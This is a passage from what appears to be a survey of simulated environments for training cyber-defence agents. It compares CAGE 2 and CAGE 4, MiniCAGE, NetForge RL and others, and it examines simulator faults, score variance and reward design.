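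Ramamurthy and Dhir also tried a network of 1,000 hosts, where the B-line attacker disrupted the operational server only 23 times in 50 episodes. This is weak evidence of good defence, because they note that it is hard to design an effective attacker for a network that large.

A general policy can beat specialised ones when parts of a network resemble each other. Dudman and Bull used a graph network to compress each CAGE 4 segment into 70 numbers, from which the agent picks one of its five actions. Five separately trained agents scored −2,773, about the same as ordinary PPO at −2,825. One agent reused in all five segments scored better, at −2,048, probably because it could learn from experience in all of them. Because it had trained on all five segments, this result is stronger evidence that shared experience helps than that the agent can defend unfamiliar networks.

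### A new network or a new attacker

A policy that works on a new network may still fail against a new attacker. Graph networks and attention remove the dependence on host order and network size, but the agent still learns its responses from the attackers it trains against. Nyberg and Johnson make this point about their own method. Their overall results combine the effects of changing the network and changing the attacker, because the tests included the B-line attacker, which the agents had not trained against.

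*Beyond CAGE* also tested a modified version of the Meander attacker on the original network. This version can attack hosts it already controls, which wastes turns, so an undefended network lost fewer points to it (794 instead of 972). The trained defenders mostly did worse against it. The ensemble's score fell from −19.45 to −26.83 and the single PPO policy's from −22.82 to −37.54. Swapping two servers while keeping the ordinary Meander lowered both scores more than changing the attacker did.

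King and colleagues slowed both standard attackers by making them idle half the time. The Cardiff agent's score worsened by as much as 1,982 per cent, because its fixed rule mistook the slow Meander for B-line and selected the wrong specialised policy. Their own agent did about as well as before, or better. However, they tested the fixed-order agent, whose play became almost random when the hosts were shuffled, so an ability to handle new networks cannot explain its resistance to slower attackers. It probably held up because it used one policy for both attackers and didn't need a rule to choose between policies.

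King and colleagues trained agents against only one of the two standard attackers. Against the other attacker, these agents did about as well as a PPO defender from *Beyond CAGE* that did not use a graph. Ondřej and colleagues warn that studies often change several things at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. Testing each agent on all four combinations of familiar and new networks with familiar and new attackers would separate the effect of a new network from the effect of a new attacker. It would also show whether an agent that copes with each change alone can cope with both together.

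## Design choices in existing environments

Testing agents on all four combinations requires an environment that can generate new networks, supports several attackers and runs fast enough to repeat training many times. Few environments offer all of this, because their designers built them for different purposes. The table compares twelve environments, using the survey by Palmer and colleagues for most of the older ones and later papers and documentation for the rest. A dash marks information that these sources do not give.

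| Environment | Purpose | Hosts | What the defender sees | Defender's actions | Time | Defenders | Emulator | Speed | Code and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Quick tests of learning methods | 2 to 100 in studies | Connections; each node's vulnerability and condition | 2 or 3 commands in one study; configurable | Turns | 1 | No | – | Public |
| CyberBattleSim | Attack research with little risk of misuse | – | – | Shut down or restart services; decoys in an extension | – | 1, in an extension | No | – | Public; other groups have extended it |
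| NASim | Training attackers | Supports large networks | No trainable defender | None | – | 0 | Only in NASimEmu | – | Public |
| CAGE 2 | Public competition | 13 | 52 bits | 145 | One step per action | 1 | Not in the public release | – | Public; repaired version available |
| MiniCAGE | Faster CAGE 2 | 13 | 78 values | 53 (145 in one paper) | One step per action | 1 | No | 15 to 950 times CAGE 2 | Public; changed since its release |
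| CAGE 4 | Competition for defender teams | 32 to 128 | 92 or 210 values | 82 or 242 | 1 to 5 ticks per action | 5 | Not in the public release | – | Public; unchanged for over a year by November 2025 |
| PrimAITE | Defence with realistic traffic | – | Condition of hardware, software and files | Host commands, firewall rules or both | – | 1 | No | – | Public |
| FARLAND | Training against increasingly skilled attackers | – | – | – | – | 1 | Yes | – | No public code found |
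| Cyberwheel | Defence based on alerts | 15 to 1,010 in studies | Alerts from simulated detectors | Decoys and isolation in one study | – | 1 | Yes | – | – |
| CyGIL | Training on real software | 9 in one experiment | No trainable defender at first | None at first | – | 0 at first | Is itself an emulator | – | – |
| CSLE | Learning with emulated copies of networks | – | Depends on the model | 2 in one model | Depends on the model | Usually 1 | Yes | – | Public |
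| NetForge RL | Defence based on logs | 15 to 30 | Encoded logs, host features, connections | 16 commands, most with a target | 1 to 4 ticks in the published examples | 3 | No | 144 steps a second; 250,000 in a reduced version | Public; new in 2026 |

The speed column is nearly empty, even though speed determines how many training runs a researcher can complete. There is also little information on maintenance. For CAGE 4, it comes from a software directory, awesome.facts.dev's *cage challenge 4*. If nobody maintains the public version, researchers have to fix its faults themselves, and two papers on "CAGE 4" may then use slightly different programs.

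Sources disagree about CybORG's emulator. Palmer and colleagues say that all four CAGE challenges have one, and *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes the emulator as a group of virtual machines on Amazon's cloud service. But the public release has no emulator, and Nyberg and Johnson report that work on it has stopped.

### Environments that are abstract on purpose

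Yawning Titan's designers chose simplicity over realism so that researchers could try out new methods quickly on ordinary computers. Its machines have no operating systems, ports or protocols. Each machine is either compromised or clean, and has a vulnerability score that sets how easily an attack succeeds. Users can redefine the network, the rewards and both sides' commands. Because the simulation is so simple, an experimenter can change one rule, such as the order of turns, and be fairly sure that the change caused any difference in the results.

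A simple environment can still produce a large observation. Bates and colleagues describe an observation vector that contains the table of connections between nodes, along with each node's vulnerability and condition. For 50 nodes, a full table has 2,500 entries, so the vector has 2,600 numbers, 50 times as many as in CAGE 2. In their experiments without decoys, the connections and vulnerabilities never changed, so only the 50 condition values carried information.

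CyberBattleSim's developers kept its attacks too abstract to run outside the simulator, to prevent anyone from using the attackers trained in it on real networks. The first version had only a basic defender that detected and stopped some attacks at random. Other researchers later added trainable defenders, honeypots and decoys, and found that the attacker's progress depended on the number and location of these traps.

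CyberBattleSim could give its defender more actions without weakening its protection against misuse. An attacker trained in it is harmless because its commands contain no working exploit code, and adding a patch command for the defender would not change that. NetForge RL also leaves out exploit code and uses a probability to determine whether each attack succeeds, yet its defenders have 16 kinds of command. CyberBattleSim's short list of defender actions probably comes more from its origin as an attack simulator than from concern for safety.

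NASim (Network Attack Simulator) is for penetration testing, in which a hired attacker looks for weaknesses. It has no trainable defender, so it is mainly useful here as a source of attackers. Palmer and colleagues cite a study that found attacks in NASim far more likely to succeed than real ones and added rules to make them harder. The difference compounds when an attacker must break into several hosts in a row. With a 90 per cent chance of success at each host, an attacker gets through four in 66 per cent of attempts, but with a 50 per cent chance, only 6 per cent. A defender trained against the stronger attacker might rebuild machines too readily. NASimEmu, an extended version, adds an emulator.

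### CAGE 4: a team on a changing network

The single defender in CAGE 2 watches the whole network, which becomes harder as the network grows. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) present CAGE 4 as a test of whether a team of learning agents can do better on an enterprise network. In the scenario, described in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the team protects a military base that coordinates drones. The network has four parts connected through the internet.

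| Part of the network | Security zones | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network A | Restricted, operational | One for each zone |
| Deployed network B | Restricted, operational | One for each zone |
| Headquarters | Public access, administration, office | One for all three zones |
| Contractor network | Drone control | None |

At the start of each episode, the simulator gives every zone between one and six servers and between three and ten user machines, each with one to five services. The eight zones therefore contain 32 to 128 machines, or 80 on average if all sizes are equally likely. The numbers of servers and user machines alone allow 48⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹³, which is too many for an agent to memorise.

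Random layouts help only if the training program uses them. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* found that the released training program for KEEP, a graph-based defender, repeats a single layout. In one test, a defender trained on fresh layouts learned more slowly but finished 70.4 points ahead of one trained on the single layout.

The attacker starts on a random machine in the undefended contractor network and always keeps a foothold there. New red agents can also appear inside the defended zones when a user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service, so blocking the contractor network is not enough to keep the attacker out. Each zone can have only one red agent, but that agent can control several machines.

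Green agents simulate users by doing local work or connecting to services, and each of these actions has a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alert. According to CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, every host has a green agent, but the sample output in CAGE Challenge's *Wrappers* lists them only on user machines. If only user machines have green agents, a network with an average of 52 user machines would produce at most about one false alert every two steps, or about 260 in a 500-step episode.

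#### Rewards that change with the mission

The team loses points when a user can't work, can't reach a service or connects to a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts a host. An episode has three phases. All missions have low priority in the first phase. Missions in deployed network A have high priority in the second, and those in deployed network B in the third.

In operational zone A, for example, the defender loses 1 point for each failed attempt at local work in the first phase, 10 in the second and 1 in the third. Restoring a machine takes five ticks and stops its user from working. If the user tries to work on every tick, the defender loses 5 points in the first phase and 50 in the second. The simulator also subtracts 1 point for each restore, which TTCP's penalty tables omit. The best response to the same alert can therefore differ between phases, so the observation has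 to include the phase.

Each phase also has a policy on which zones may communicate. In the second phase, operational zone A should be cut off from everything else, and restricted zone A should connect only to headquarters. The defenders see both this policy and the firewall's current settings. Users attempt only connections that the policy allows, so a simple rule that blocks all others should never interrupt them. A learned traffic-control policy needs to do better than this rule.

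#### Time, messages and the size of the interface

Actions take different amounts of time, and neither side can cancel one once it has started.

| Defender's action | Ticks | Attacker's action | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Fast scan (75% chance of an alert) | 1 |
| Analyse | 2 | Quiet scan (25% chance of an alert) | 3 |
| Place a decoy | 2 | Escalate to root access | 2 |
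| Remove | 3 | Disrupt a service | 2 |
| Restore | 5 | Exploit | 4 |

An attacker that scans quietly needs nine ticks instead of seven to reach root access, but is much less likely to raise an alert. If a fast scan raises one, the defender has four ticks before the exploit finishes, enough to analyse the host and then place a decoy. The defender has less time after a break-in, because an attacker that escalates immediately gains root access before a three-tick removal is complete.

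The defenders can exchange 8-bit messages, and the researcher decides what the bits mean. One message can use four bits to identify any of a zone's 16 possible hosts and the other four to describe that host's condition. Reporting one yes-or-no fact about all 16 hosts takes two messages.

The number of values in a defender's observation is

1 + n(3S + 2H) + 32

where n is the number of zones it defends, S = 9 is the number of subnets and H = 16 is the number of host places per zone. The 1 is for the mission phase and the 32 for messages from the other four defenders. This gives 92 values for a defender with one zone and 210 for the one at headquarters. Only 32 of the 92 values are about hosts, two for each place: whether monitoring has detected a malicious process, and whether it has detected a malicious connection. A CAGE 2 defender gets four bits per host, so CAGE 4 adds a great deal of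 detail about the network but gives less about each machine.

The action lists have 82 and 242 entries, as calculated earlier. When a host slot is empty, the wrapper replaces that slot's commands with "sleep" and supplies an action mask. An agent that ignores the mask and picks one of these commands wastes a turn but doesn't cause an error.

The competition also limited computing time. A submission had to finish 100 episodes of 500 steps within three hours on a small cloud server, which leaves an average of 0.216 seconds per step for the simulator and all five defenders. Five defenders searching in turn for 0.05 seconds each, the shortest search time in the C-POMCP results described earlier, would exceed that average. The time limit therefore favoured trained policies and hand-written rules over methods that search or run a large language model at every step.

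### FARLAND and the case for more detail

FARLAND's designers took almost the opposite position from CyberBattleSim's, arguing that a defender must train against sophisticated attackers to be able to stop them later. According to Palmer and colleagues, they also saw network defence as a range of games with different attack methods, defender actions and requirements for keeping services available, rather than as one game with fixed rules.

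FARLAND increases the difficulty gradually. Its attackers are probabilistic programs whose settings determine how likely they are to use each technique. An optimiser can adjust these settings to find the behaviour that most harms the current defender. Ordinary users also follow a probabilistic model, so the defender has to distinguish attacks from normal variation.

The games run on a software-defined network, in which a central program controls how the switches direct traffic. A defender can reconfigure the network during an attack as well as clean machines. An episode can end when the attacker succeeds or gives up after being contained, when time runs out, or when the defender stops the game and accepts a penalty. Researchers can check trained policies in an emulator, which has an extra layer of virtualisation so that hostile programs can run safely on shared supercomputers.

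Palmer and colleagues could not find public code for FARLAND, so other groups can't easily test whether these features produce better defenders. PrimAITE is public and more detailed than Yawning Titan. Dudman and Bull cite its network characteristics, background users and more realistic attack techniques.

No environment in the survey had all eleven properties that Palmer and colleagues wanted, although each property appeared in at least one. An environment can also be detailed in some parts and simple in others. CAGE 4, for instance, has random networks and actions of different durations, but provides only two bits of evidence about each host.

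### MiniCAGE: the same task with less machinery

Emerson and colleagues built MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, by removing parts of the simulation that the task doesn't need. CybORG, the original simulator, keeps detailed records of files and processes, which it searches to work out what each agent sees. MiniCAGE stores the relevant facts as arrays of numbers. With 100 copies of the network running, the attacker's access to the host Ent0 in all of them is one column of 100 numbers, which the processor can update in a single operation.

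Besides its speed, MiniCAGE differs from CAGE 2 in three ways. Researchers can train the attacker as well as the defender. The observation includes extra information on scans and decoys. The defender has one decoy command per host, which by default places the strongest decoy that works there.

That last change removes less choice than it seems to, because nearly two thirds of the 104 decoy actions in CAGE 2 can't succeed. The compatibility table published with MiniCAGE lists only 37 pairs of host and decoy that work, and User4, Ent1 and Ent2 accept only one kind of decoy each.

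#### Is it really the same task?

Emerson and colleagues tested whether MiniCAGE behaves like the original by pairing three scripted defenders with the two attackers, B-line and Meander. One defender does nothing, one responds to attacks by restoring hosts and one relies on decoys. Each of the six pairings ran for 500 episodes of 100 steps in both simulators. The two simulators' average rewards had a correlation of 1.00, and every average was within the other simulator's standard error.

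The correlation alone is weak evidence that MiniCAGE matches CybORG, because it would also be 1.00 if MiniCAGE doubled every penalty. The close match between the averages is much stronger evidence. But scripted defenders visit only some of the possible situations, and judging by their names, none of the three depends much on "analyse". A learning agent tries far more combinations, so it is more likely to find a difference between the two environments. Training an agent in MiniCAGE and testing it in CybORG would be a better check.

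Emerson and colleagues found that CAGE 2 confuses two kinds of decoy, misses some attacks and applies penalties only after certain exploits. If MiniCAGE corrects these bugs, its scores should differ from CAGE 2's wherever the bugs affect the results. The scores may match because the bugs did not affect the six pairings, or because MiniCAGE reproduces some of them.

#### The number of actions

Published counts of MiniCAGE's actions differ. Bates and colleagues give 145 and describe its observations and actions as exactly those of CAGE 2. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give 53 actions and an observation of 78 values in *SoK*, a review of common mistakes in reinforcement learning for security.

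The smaller number fits the design that Emerson and colleagues describe. Four commands on each of 13 hosts, plus one command to do nothing, make 4 × 13 + 1 = 53 actions. The 78 values are six per host, which would be the original four bits plus one for scans and one for decoys. The paper that gives 145 has three authors, all of whom also worked on the review that gives 53. The figure of 145 most likely describes the original challenge, although they may have restored the full list of actions for their experiments. A task with 53 actions is easier to explore, so it is important to check the size of the action list in the code before comparing results from the two papers.

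#### How much faster it is

Emerson and colleagues timed both simulators at four workloads and found that MiniCAGE ran about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times as fast as the other simulator. These figures exclude the time a learning algorithm needs to choose actions and update its network.

### NetForge RL: actions that overlap and a separate fast version

Jankowski designed NetForge RL to combine high speed, several defenders and log-based observations, a combination he found in no other open environment. One attacker faces three defenders, each responsible for a zone. Every episode generates a network with three to five subnets and 15 to 30 active hosts. Training and testing use separate pools of networks, so no defender is tested on a layout it has trained on. The five scenarios range from ransomware to an attack on industrial equipment.

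#### Overlapping actions

Each agent can perform only one action at a time, and the action takes effect only when its duration ends. For example, to enter the most secure zone, the attacker needs a stolen administrator token, a digital pass that proves its identity. Stealing the token takes two ticks and using it takes one. The defender can cancel all stolen tokens, but this takes four ticks and 50 units of effort, which reduces its reward.

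The token theft appears in the logs only when it is complete. If the attacker uses the token immediately, the attacker is inside the secure zone three ticks before a cancellation can take effect, so cancelling the token revokes the attacker's access but doesn't prevent the entry. Isolating the attacker's target takes one tick and one unit of effort. This can stop the entry because the defender wins ties, but only if the log arrives without delay and the defender guesses the right target.

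The full version skips ticks when nothing happens and includes the elapsed time in the observation, so a learner can discount rewards by time.

#### Observations of fixed size

NetForge RL pads every network to 100 host places. The defender receives 10,617 numbers:

| Part of the observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Which hosts can reach which others (100 × 100) | 10,000 |
| Features of local hosts and the zone | 256 |
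| Mask of allowed commands and targets | 132 |
| Encoded logs | 128 |
| Information shared between defenders | 100 |
| Time since the last step | 1 |

The reachability table makes up 94 per cent of the observation, but with 30 active hosts, at most 900 of its 10,000 entries can describe real connections. A first layer of 64 units would use 640,000 of its 679,488 weights for this table. Jankowski calls the format wasteful for ordinary networks and plans to offer graphs instead.

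The defender chooses a command and a target separately. The action space has room for 32 commands, of which the defenders use 16, and 100 targets. As with other multi-discrete actions, the mask can't forbid a particular command-target pair, such as "analyse" on a host without the monitoring software the command needs.

Prerequisites like this also affect the attacker, and can make a benchmark look easier than it is. An exploit in NetForge RL fails unless the attacker has scanned the target first. In Jankowski's tests, a scripted attacker that skipped the scan never compromised a host, so any defender would have seemed perfect against it. An attacker that scanned first compromised an average of 2.3 hosts against a rule-based defender.

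#### The reduced version

The fast version replaces logs with alert scores but keeps the hosts, connections, rewards and action times. A single copy runs at about 300 steps per second, only twice as fast as the full version's 144, so nearly all of the top speed of 2.5 × 10⁵ steps per second comes from running 4,096 copies at once. Jankowski also reports a million "agent-steps" per second, which is the same speed with each of the four agents counted separately.

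He recommends the fast version for debugging a training program and estimating how much computation it needs. He has not validated either version against real network data.

### What speed buys

A faster simulator shortens training only until the learning algorithm becomes the slowest part. If the simulator takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, training as a whole becomes

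1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With f = 0.9, a simulator that runs 15 times as fast speeds up training 6.3 times, and one that runs 950 times as fast speeds it up only 9.9 times. Jankowski's training run shows a similar limit. It took about a minute for 246,000 steps, which the fast version could simulate in about one second at its top speed. Learning probably took most of the rest, although the run may also have used fewer copies.

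#### Longer runs

Researchers can use the time they save to train for longer. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security. The most common problem, which affected 71.2 per cent of the papers, concerned policy convergence, or whether training had continued until the policy stopped changing.

Stopping training early can reverse which method scores higher. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* compared training KEEP with and without a check that stops busy defenders from issuing orders. After 100 updates, the version without the check was ahead in all four pairs of runs. From 200 updates on, it was behind in all four, by 62.6 to 460 points.

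#### More runs

Two training runs can produce very different defenders even when only the random seed differs. In the same audit, three KEEP training runs of 2,000 updates each scored about −190, −219 and −317, a standard deviation of about 66 points. Testing each defender for longer would not reduce this spread, because the policies differ.

The number of runs needed for a fair comparison follows from this spread. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two methods, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs roughly

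n = 16(σ/δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The tree-search defender ACDZero scored 43.65 points better than KEEP's published result. With σ = 66, confirming a difference of that size would take about 37 runs of each method. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and ACDZero may vary less than KEEP, but a comparison of one run with another is clearly too little.

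With 40,000 episodes of 500 steps, each run needs 20 million steps. A simulator running at 144 steps per second would take 39 hours for one run and about 60 days for 37 runs. At 15 times that speed, the 37 runs would take four days of simulation.

Bates and colleagues used 25 runs for each setting, and their whole project took about 1,478 processor days, even with the fast simulators Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE. With a slower simulator, they would have had to test fewer reward functions or use fewer runs, and they might have missed how often a reward fails to produce a good defender.

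KEEP's released training program generates 25 episodes for every update but learns from only five. Generating only those five cuts the simulation work by 80 per cent, without a faster simulator or any change to what the agent learns from. Learning from all 25, with a fifth as many updates, closed about half the gap between one run's score and the released defender's, but made no clear difference in a second run.

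A faster environment is useful only if it still contains the problem under study. MiniCAGE can supply extra runs for research on CAGE 2 because its task is nearly the same. NetForge RL's fast version cannot supply runs for research on a defender that reads logs, so those experiments still have to run at 144 steps per second per copy.

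## What benchmark scores measure and whether they carry over to real networks

Extra training runs make a score more precise, but they can't correct a fault in the simulator that produced it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that works only because of a bug.

### Three kinds of fault in CAGE 2

Emerson and colleagues group the faults they found in CAGE 2 into three classes, each of which an agent could exploit in a different way.

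The first class is actions that do not work as intended. Restoring a host is supposed to delete its decoys, but one kind of decoy, Femitter, cannot be removed. If Femitter survives, the defender can restore the host repeatedly without losing the decoy's protection. Femitter is also the only decoy that works on the enterprise servers Ent1 and Ent2, and every route to the operational server passes through Ent2. Some exploits also fail on hosts where they should succeed, so an agent may learn to leave those hosts unguarded.

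The second class is inconsistent rewards. Only certain exploits reliably trigger the penalty for a lost host, and decoys influence which exploit the attacker tries. An agent could therefore learn to improve its score by placing decoys that catch the penalised exploits and leave the attacker an unpenalised one, even though the attacker would still take the host.

The third class is break-ins that don't show up in the defender's readings, which are much more common on some hosts than on others. An agent can compensate by memorising the attacker's script. If B-line usually breaks into a certain host two steps after a certain scan, the agent can restore that host at that point without any sign of a break-in. This fails against an attacker that follows a different schedule.

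Emerson and colleagues think the faults probably influenced agents' strategies, but they did not measure how many points each fault is worth.

### What two CAGE 2 defenders did

Two agents can reach similar scores in very different ways, and their scores don't show wasted effort. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recorded the true state of each host before and after every action by two leading CAGE 2 defenders. These were the winning Cardiff agent and the Alan Turing Institute's Mindrake, which each played 9,000 episodes.

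About 56 per cent of the Cardiff agent's commands were "remove", which evicts an attacker with ordinary access. Only 0.26 per cent of its commands were removes aimed at a host where the attacker had such access, so fewer than one remove in 200 could have evicted an attacker. The agent used "remove" as its default when it had nothing else to do. CAGE 2 does not penalise this, but on a real network, ending programs on healthy machines would interrupt people's work.

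Between 65 and 70 per cent of the two agents' restores were on hosts where the attacker had only ordinary access. Claypoole and colleagues point out that "remove" would have worked there without the 1-point penalty. Restoring may still have made sense, because between a fifth and a quarter of successful exploits gave the attacker root access immediately, and "remove" fails against root access. The original CAGE 2 also reported "remove" as successful whether or not it had worked, so a defender that tried it first needed another turn of analysis to find out.

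The attackers also wasted many of their actions. About 40 per cent of their service scans hit hosts they had already scanned, and 40 to 45 per cent of their escalation attempts were on hosts where they already had root access. A defender that does well against them has therefore had many turns in which the attacker gained nothing.

Mindrake relied mainly on decoys, which blocked up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would have given root access directly. The Cardiff agent relied on the analyse and remove actions, but the attackers' break-ins followed similar patterns against both agents, and the Cardiff agent finished only narrowly ahead. CAGE 2 leaves out the expense of maintaining decoys, which would matter to an organisation choosing between the two. Claypoole and colleagues broadly agreed with the official evaluation but could not reproduce its exact scores.

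### The CAGE 4 audit

In November 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* examined the newer challenge in much more depth. The audit re-ran two defender teams, King and colleagues' graph-based KEEP and the hierarchical H-MARL Expert, which has a hand-written master rule. Later papers use these teams as the standard comparisons because their developers released code and trained weights. None of the developers of the four entries above KEEP on the leaderboard did so.

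The re-run came close to both published scores. KEEP scored −191.34, compared with −193.68 on the leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, compared with a published −129.53. The audit's criticism is about how to interpret these scores.

#### The same defence with two different scores

CAGE 4 penalises restore orders even when it ignores them because the defender is busy. To measure the effect of sending orders to busy defenders, the audit added a supervisor to KEEP. The supervisor was a simple rule that had access to the true state and ordered a restore whenever the attacker held a host. One version sent its orders at every step, and the other waited until the defender was free.

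The defenders carried out the same actions in both versions in all 100 episodes. The first version scored −520.29 and the second −192.84. The entire 327-point difference came from orders that the simulator had ignored.

Penalties for restores also explain much of the gap between the two released teams. In the paired comparison, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL −136.43.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
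| Restores ordered per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of total loss due to the restore penalty | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score when the team waits for busy defenders | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score when it does not wait | −286.90 | −282.41 |

The restore penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points separating the teams. If neither team waited for its defenders to become free, the gap would be 4.49 points.

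The same fault may have hurt the performance of the language-model defenders described earlier, whose prompt left out the option to sleep. Their developers grouped 499 actions from one episode by the model's stated reasons. In one group of 101 actions, the model's stated reasons mentioned that a decoy was still being set up, but the model ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator ignores any order sent while a decoy is being set up.

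Ignored orders can also reverse a research finding. The audit's researchers first concluded that H-MARL was harder to supervise than KEEP. Against a more destructive attacker, a supervisor that did not wait for busy defenders recovered 14.0 per cent of the additional loss for H-MARL and 48.7 per cent for KEEP. When it waited, it recovered 58.7 and 67.3 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. The earlier gap arose because H-MARL's defenders were busy more often. A burst of interventions also did worse than evenly spaced ones when the supervisor did not wait, but 162.9 points better when it did.

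Another weakness is that the official script sums the rewards returned by each submission's own wrapper, so a wrapper could alter the submission's score. The audit reports no case of this.

#### How much of a score is chance

The official script fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the defender, which picks its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities. Two tests of the same policy on the same networks therefore give different scores. For KEEP, this randomness and its effects on how the attacker and users then behave account for 88.9 per cent of the variation between episodes, and differences between the generated networks account for the rest.

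The standard error of a 100-episode average is about 6.3 points. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL is therefore too large to be due to chance in testing. The top two leaderboard entries, however, are only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the rule of thumb for comparing training runs in the previous section, applied to episodes, gives

16 × (63/4.65)² ≈ 2,900 episodes

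for each entry to confirm a difference of that size, where 63 is the standard deviation of a single episode.

Training results also vary by chance, even when training starts from a finished policy. The audit trained KEEP's released policy further against a harsher attacker in three separate runs. One run improved the score by an average of 69.8 points, while the other two lowered it by 52.1 and 124.2 points.

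How the policy picks actions matters even more. KEEP scored −187.32 when it sampled from its probabilities and −552.22 when it always took the most probable action. The audit does not explain the drop, but hidden information may contribute. If two situations look identical to the defender, a fixed response can be wrong every time in one of them, whereas a random one will sometimes be right in both. Scores from papers that don't state which method they used can differ by hundreds of points for this reason alone.

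#### Other attackers and other measures

Wrecker, the destructive attacker in the supervision test, has the same commands as the standard attacker but uses them in a more targeted way. Once it has root access in a subnet it has not finished exploring, it spends 5 per cent of its actions on exploration instead of 50 per cent, and it keeps returning to machines it already controls. KEEP scored −1,115.65 against it and H-MARL −842.76, about six times their usual losses. H-MARL still lost less than KEEP, but a score against the standard attacker is a very poor guide to how large the losses could become.

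Some papers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that were justified. The figure depends on what counts as justified. For KEEP's restores, it is 45.6 per cent if the attacker must have been on the host, and 71.6 per cent if any unhandled alert about the host is enough. High precision doesn't guarantee a good score. The supervisor that scored −520.29 had a precision of 65.2 per cent by the stricter measure.

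#### Five published comparisons

The audit also checked five sets of published results: the official leaderboard, the results for the tree-search defender ACDZero, and three other works from 2026 (Trident, which uses language models to attack trained defenders; HC-MARL, a hierarchical team; and Shaikh and colleagues' study of attacking agents). None includes enough information about the defender, randomness, scoring method and attacker to compare its numbers with others.

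| Results | Main obstacles to comparison |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Gives one average per entry, without seeds or the method of picking actions |
| Trident | Retrained KEEP itself; its "±" is the spread between whole test runs, not between episodes |
| ACDZero | Reports precision without defining a justified recovery; gives no restore counts |
| HC-MARL | Uses seven defenders instead of five; compares itself with the weaker Meta version of H-MARL |
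| Shaikh and colleagues | Does not identify the H-MARL version or report seeds and spread |

HC-MARL's action table lists 232.5 restores per episode, which should lose at least 232.5 points, but the paper reports a total loss of only 146.2. Either the reward leaves out the restore penalty or the scored runs used far fewer restores.

The audit recommends that future papers identify the exact trained policy and code, report the random seeds and the spread of results, define what they score and on which scenario, name the attacker, and state whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out. These details fit in a paragraph. The audit's measurements cover only CAGE 4 and two teams, so other simulators may not have the same problems.

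### Measuring security separately from reward

Total rewards cannot be meaningfully compared between agents trained on different reward functions. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, by Bates and colleagues, therefore scores all agents by the number of infected machines, counted both during and after each step. The paper compares five reward functions in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2, with 25 training runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes per run.

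Three of the rewards are sparse, meaning that agents gain or lose points in only a few situations. The dense rewards penalise each infected machine, and the most detailed one also penalises costly actions. The table shows the average number of infected machines for PPO agents. The Yawning Titan figures cover all network sizes and turn orders, with decoys available.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of results |
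|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 while the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: +1 while safe, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse: −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense: −1 per infected machine | 6.29 | – | – |
| Dense: detailed penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, "safe" means that no machine is infected, and the worst outcome is that all of them are. In MiniCAGE, "safe" also requires that the attacker is still in the user subnet, and the worst outcome is disruption of the operational server.

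The +1 reward works well partly because every episode starts in a safe state, so even an untrained agent earns some points and can learn what stops it earning more. The reward that only penalises the worst outcome leaves the agent with almost nothing to learn from as it improves, because that outcome becomes rare.

Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce better and less risky defenders. Their Yawning Titan results support both claims, but their MiniCAGE results support only the first. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained with the +1 reward did slightly better on average than those trained with the standard CAGE 2 reward, but considerably worse in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

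The MiniCAGE agents also failed in different ways:

| Average per episode | +1 reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations to root access, enterprise subnet | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Escalations to root access, operational subnet | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The agents with the standard reward apparently let the attacker in often but nearly always evicted it before it could disrupt the server. The +1 agents kept the attacker out of the important subnets far more successfully, but when it got in, it usually caused a disruption. The standard reward may well be the better choice for a factory that must keep running, while the +1 reward looks better if the main danger is stolen data. The average number of infected machines doesn't show this difference, so Hicks and colleagues recommend also reporting which hosts the attacker reaches, how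 it attacks them and where the defender acts.

### Moving an agent out of its simulator

Even a carefully chosen score measures performance only in the environment that produced it. The natural next test for a CAGE defender would be CybORG's own emulator, but the developers never released one publicly. The Cyberwheel team tried to extend CAGE 2 but, according to Hicks and colleagues, found six problems that led them to build a new environment instead. These included the missing emulator, observations that scaled poorly and a network layout that was hard to change.

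#### NASimEmu

NASimEmu, an extension of the attack simulator NASim, has a simulator and an emulator that share an interface. In both, the agent scans machines, runs exploits and tries to gain higher privileges. The simulator applies a rule to determine whether an exploit works, while the emulator runs a real attack tool against a virtual machine. Because actions and observations have the same format in both, an agent moved from one to the other doesn't need retraining to handle a new format.

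Hicks and colleagues recommend this shared-interface design because researchers can compare the simulator's predictions with what happens on real software. The shared interface doesn't guarantee that the predictions are correct. NASimEmu trains attackers, so its results may not apply to defenders, who have to interpret much less direct evidence.

#### CSLE

The CSLE platform builds its simulation from measurements instead of hand-written rules. *CSLE* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers build an emulated copy of a network, called a digital twin, and run attacks and normal activity on it. They use the measurements to create a simple simulation, where the agent trains.

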